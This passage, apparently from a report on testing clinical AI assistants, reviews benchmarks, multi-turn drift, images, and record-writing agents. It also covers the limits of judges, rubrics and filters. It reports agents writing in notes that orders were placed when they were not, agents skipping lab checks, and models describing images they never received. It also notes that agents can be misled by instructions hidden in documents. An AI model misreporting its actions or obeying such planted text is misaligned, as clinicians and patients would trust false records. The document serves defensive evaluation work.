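Wu and colleagues explored the difference by entering the 100 original cases into several clinical AI products by hand. Wherever they also had API results, the product scored lower. They did the manual tests in April and May 2026 and the automated ones in May and June, and they caution that an update in between could explain some of the gap. One company said it was updating its system and asked for a retest. The finding is a good reason for a hospital to test the finished product, but it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

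The choice of test can reverse a ranking. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, did worse than GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In NOHARM, the clinical tools did better. The *Nature Medicine* study used established medical benchmarks, while most of NOHARM's cases are private and its scoring heavily penalizes dangerous omissions. Either result could be right for its own task, so a hospital can't learn from either one which kind of product would answer its patients best.

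Tests of the underlying model's text cannot find faults that exist only in the product, such as the unreliable crisis banner that Ramaswamy and colleagues discovered in ChatGPT Health.

### Long conversations

A test that sends one message and grades one reply can't show whether an assistant, or a filter that checks its answers, combines details from several messages. Maria might mention her blood pressure tablets in her first message, the headache in her third and aspirin in her fifth. The assistant has to consider all three to answer safely, and the filter has to consider them to check the answer.

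*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real exchanges between patients and physicians, with the physicians' replies as the standard. GPT-5 scored 41% on the patients' opening questions, compared with 90% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a judge model grades the patient threads against a rubric. Still, GPT-5 did poorly before the conversations got long, so the difficulty starts with how patients write. GPT-4o started with a lower score than GPT-5 and lost 8.0 points by the third exchange. The study calls this a relatively small loss and suggests that GPT-4o's shorter, more cautious replies may have helped.

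*MedKGEval* (2025) likewise found that diagnosis and history-taking tended to get worse as the number of exchanges rose. Length may not be the cause, because difficult cases probably take more questions. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) addresses this problem by giving the model the same case piece by piece under controlled conditions. A hospital could similarly split its existing test messages into several turns and compare the results.

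Patients can also talk a model out of a correct answer. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) reports that models become less committed to their first answer when a user keeps raising alternatives, and get worse at recognizing the right explanation when the user suggests it. An anxious patient who asks "but couldn't it just be stress?" three times may unintentionally have an effect similar to an attack.

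### Other languages and images

*JMedEthicBench* (2026) tested how well models follow medical safety rules in Japanese conversations when a user keeps pushing them. The median safety score was about 9.5 for the first reply, 6.5 for the second and 5.5 for the third. The scores of models with extra medical training fell below 4.0 by the third reply.

A test that stopped after one message would have rated these models as very safe. The medical models were also vulnerable in the study's English version of the test, which points to limits in their safety training and means that Japanese itself is probably not the cause. *MedKGEval* found broadly the same downward trend in Chinese and English, which suggests that long conversations are a problem in many languages. Even so, a hospital with Spanish-speaking patients can't assume that its assistant is as safe in Spanish as in English. It has to run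 the same cases in both languages, through the filter as well as the model, because an English word list won't match "dolor de pecho" (chest pain).

NOHARM uses only text, but tests that include images can also miss failures. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored highly on medical imaging tests without receiving the images, and sometimes confidently described the missing images. A high score may show only that the model can guess from the wording of the question. A hospital can check this by removing the image or swapping it for another patient's. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using the image. Images can also affect safety behavior. In the back pain study, models often dropped their disclaimers when a question included one.

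### Agents that place orders

An assistant that can write to medical records can make mistakes that never appear in its reply. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 tasks in a simulated records system containing altered versions of real patients' records. The tasks took an average of 27 steps, such as looking up results, prescribing drugs, ordering tests and writing notes. Software then inspected the record to see what the model had done.

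GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. A task counted as complete only if the model passed all of its checkpoints, of which there were about seven. If the checkpoints were independent, passing 89% of them would mean completing about 46% of the tasks, so GPT-5.5 may have done most of the work correctly in many of the tasks it failed. These models date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

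GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three runs on only 28% of the tasks, so one successful demonstration is weak evidence that an agent will complete the same task again.

Omissions were common here too. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed at clinical reasoning, they often left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning, and rarely reached the wrong conclusion. When they failed to carry out an action, they had usually described it in the note without placing the order. A doctor who read only the note would think, for example, that a scan had been booked.

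*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether automated checks catch such mistakes. Ghafouri copied correct runs from an earlier simulated records test, planted one fault in each copy, and gave the 416 faulty versions to three kinds of checker: the test's own grader, which has the expected result; a set of fixed rules with access to the full record; and a majority vote of six judge models.

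| Planted fault | Test's own grader | Fixed rules | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required laboratory check (38) | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral (60) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reported a value that contradicts the record (60) | 100% | 70% | 35% |
| All eight types (416) | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The grader passed all 38 runs with a skipped laboratory check because the final order was still correct. An agent that orders potassium without looking up the patient's potassium level may still place a dangerous order for another patient. The rules found the same kind of shortcut in 9 of the 587 runs that had no planted fault and that the grader had passed.

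The judges' accuracy depended heavily on what they were shown. When given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and did no better than chance at telling faulty runs from correct ones. They did much better when given the agent's actions and the record system's responses. Adding the agent's explanation didn't help overall, and it made the judges worse at spotting misreported values.

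Together, the rules and the majority vote caught 97% of the faults. That figure is probably optimistic for a hospital, because Ghafouri designed both the faults and the rules, and a run had to pass the rules to serve as a correct example. The rules therefore could not raise false alarms on the correct runs.

Agents that read outside documents can also be misled by hostile instructions hidden in the text.

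### One list of harms, three safeguards

Hospitals often base the red team's cases, the judge's rubric and the filter's rules on the same list of harms, so a harm missing from the list can get past all three. Suppose the list includes unsafe drug combinations but not headaches in pregnancy. The red team won't set out to write a case like Maria's, and if one turns up by chance, the judge has no criterion for it. When Maria herself writes to the portal, the filter has no rule against the incomplete reply and lets it through. The dashboard shows no failures of this kind because none of the three checks for them.

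Adding safeguards helps much less when they miss the same failures. If the red team, the judge and the filter each missed 10% of dangerous replies for unrelated reasons, only 0.1% would get past all three. If all three missed the same 10% because those replies weren't on the list of harms to check for, all 10% would get through.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a fixed rubric can miss. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical test sets, made a copy of each answer with one error added, and scored both versions with the test set's own rubric. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, where the rubric performed best, the original answer beat the altered one only 60% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

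Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of the planted errors, and 80% of their reviews concluded that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Reviewers agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds were important errors, but the rubrics were especially bad at detecting them. For example, a rubric might require the answer to recommend a certain drug, and an answer with the right drug at the wrong dose meets that requirement.

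When judges and physicians apply the same criteria, their agreement can't show whether those criteria cover everything that matters. In the HealthBench test by Pan and colleagues, for example, the judge agreed with physicians on nearly every reply, but both were using the same criteria.

When Farrow and colleagues added criteria for the kinds of error they had planted, the rubric caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments. It also flagged some genuine studies as invented, especially recent ones. They then checked each claim against search results, which doesn't require predicting the error. This caught about 78% of a sample of planted errors that the rubrics had missed, but it also found unsupported claims in 55% of the original answers. Some of those may have been real errors, since nobody had verified those answers.

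### Ways to find what the list leaves out

Clinicians who review an assistant's answers can notice a danger that isn't in any rubric. But clinicians disagree. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, the two reviewers of each planted error reached the same verdict only 69% of the time. Clinicians, like patients, can also overlook an omission because a fluent answer looks complete. Reviewers should therefore write down what a safe reply must contain before they read the assistant's version, and some of them should be people who did not write the original list.

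**Private test cases.** Developers can't train a model on cases they have never seen. Wu and colleagues published 30% of NOHARM's cases and kept 70% private. To see how cheating would show up in the scores, they had two models memorize the public cases. Both scored nearly perfectly on those but not on the private ones, and none of the systems in the main study showed that pattern. However, private cases address only memorization. If the same team writes them from the same list of harms, they will have the same gaps as the public cases. Past complaints and safety incidents are a better source of cases because they include problems nobody predicted.

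Wu and colleagues tested three ways of using models to check answers. A model reviewed its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or one model combined several independent answers. Combinations of models from different companies did better than those in which one company's models reviewed themselves. Reviewing another model's work beat self-review by an average of 2.6 points. But the results depended on a strong model producing the final answer, and some combinations did worse than a single good model.

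In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) found larger gains. Four models answered each of 100 eye cases and ranked one another's answers anonymously, and one of them then wrote a final version. With the leading commercial models, the share of potentially harmful answers fell from 22.5% to 10.0%. The 22.5% is the average across the four models, so a hospital that already uses the best of them might gain less. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers, and no clinicians were involved. The method also takes nine model calls per question, which would be slow and expensive for a portal.

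These gains seem to conflict with Ghafouri's results, where six judges together scored only 0.85 at telling faulty runs from correct ones, compared with 0.81 for the best judge alone. The difference may arise because a model that combines answers can keep a useful point found in only one of them, whereas a majority vote discards a warning from a single judge. Combining answers is therefore the better remedy for omissions, but it can't supply advice missing from all of them.

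**Live monitoring.** Real patients will eventually write messages that the testers did not imagine, and the few bad replies are hard to find among thousands of good ones. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of an agent's runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Fox and colleagues found that alarm thresholds set on their test notes didn't carry over to notes from commercial products, so a hospital has to set them again on its own data.

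Since an omission may leave no sign in the conversation, the hospital should also look at what happened afterwards. If Maria arrives at the emergency department two days after asking about aspirin, software can link the record of that visit to her chat and send both to a clinician, who can add headaches in pregnancy to the list.
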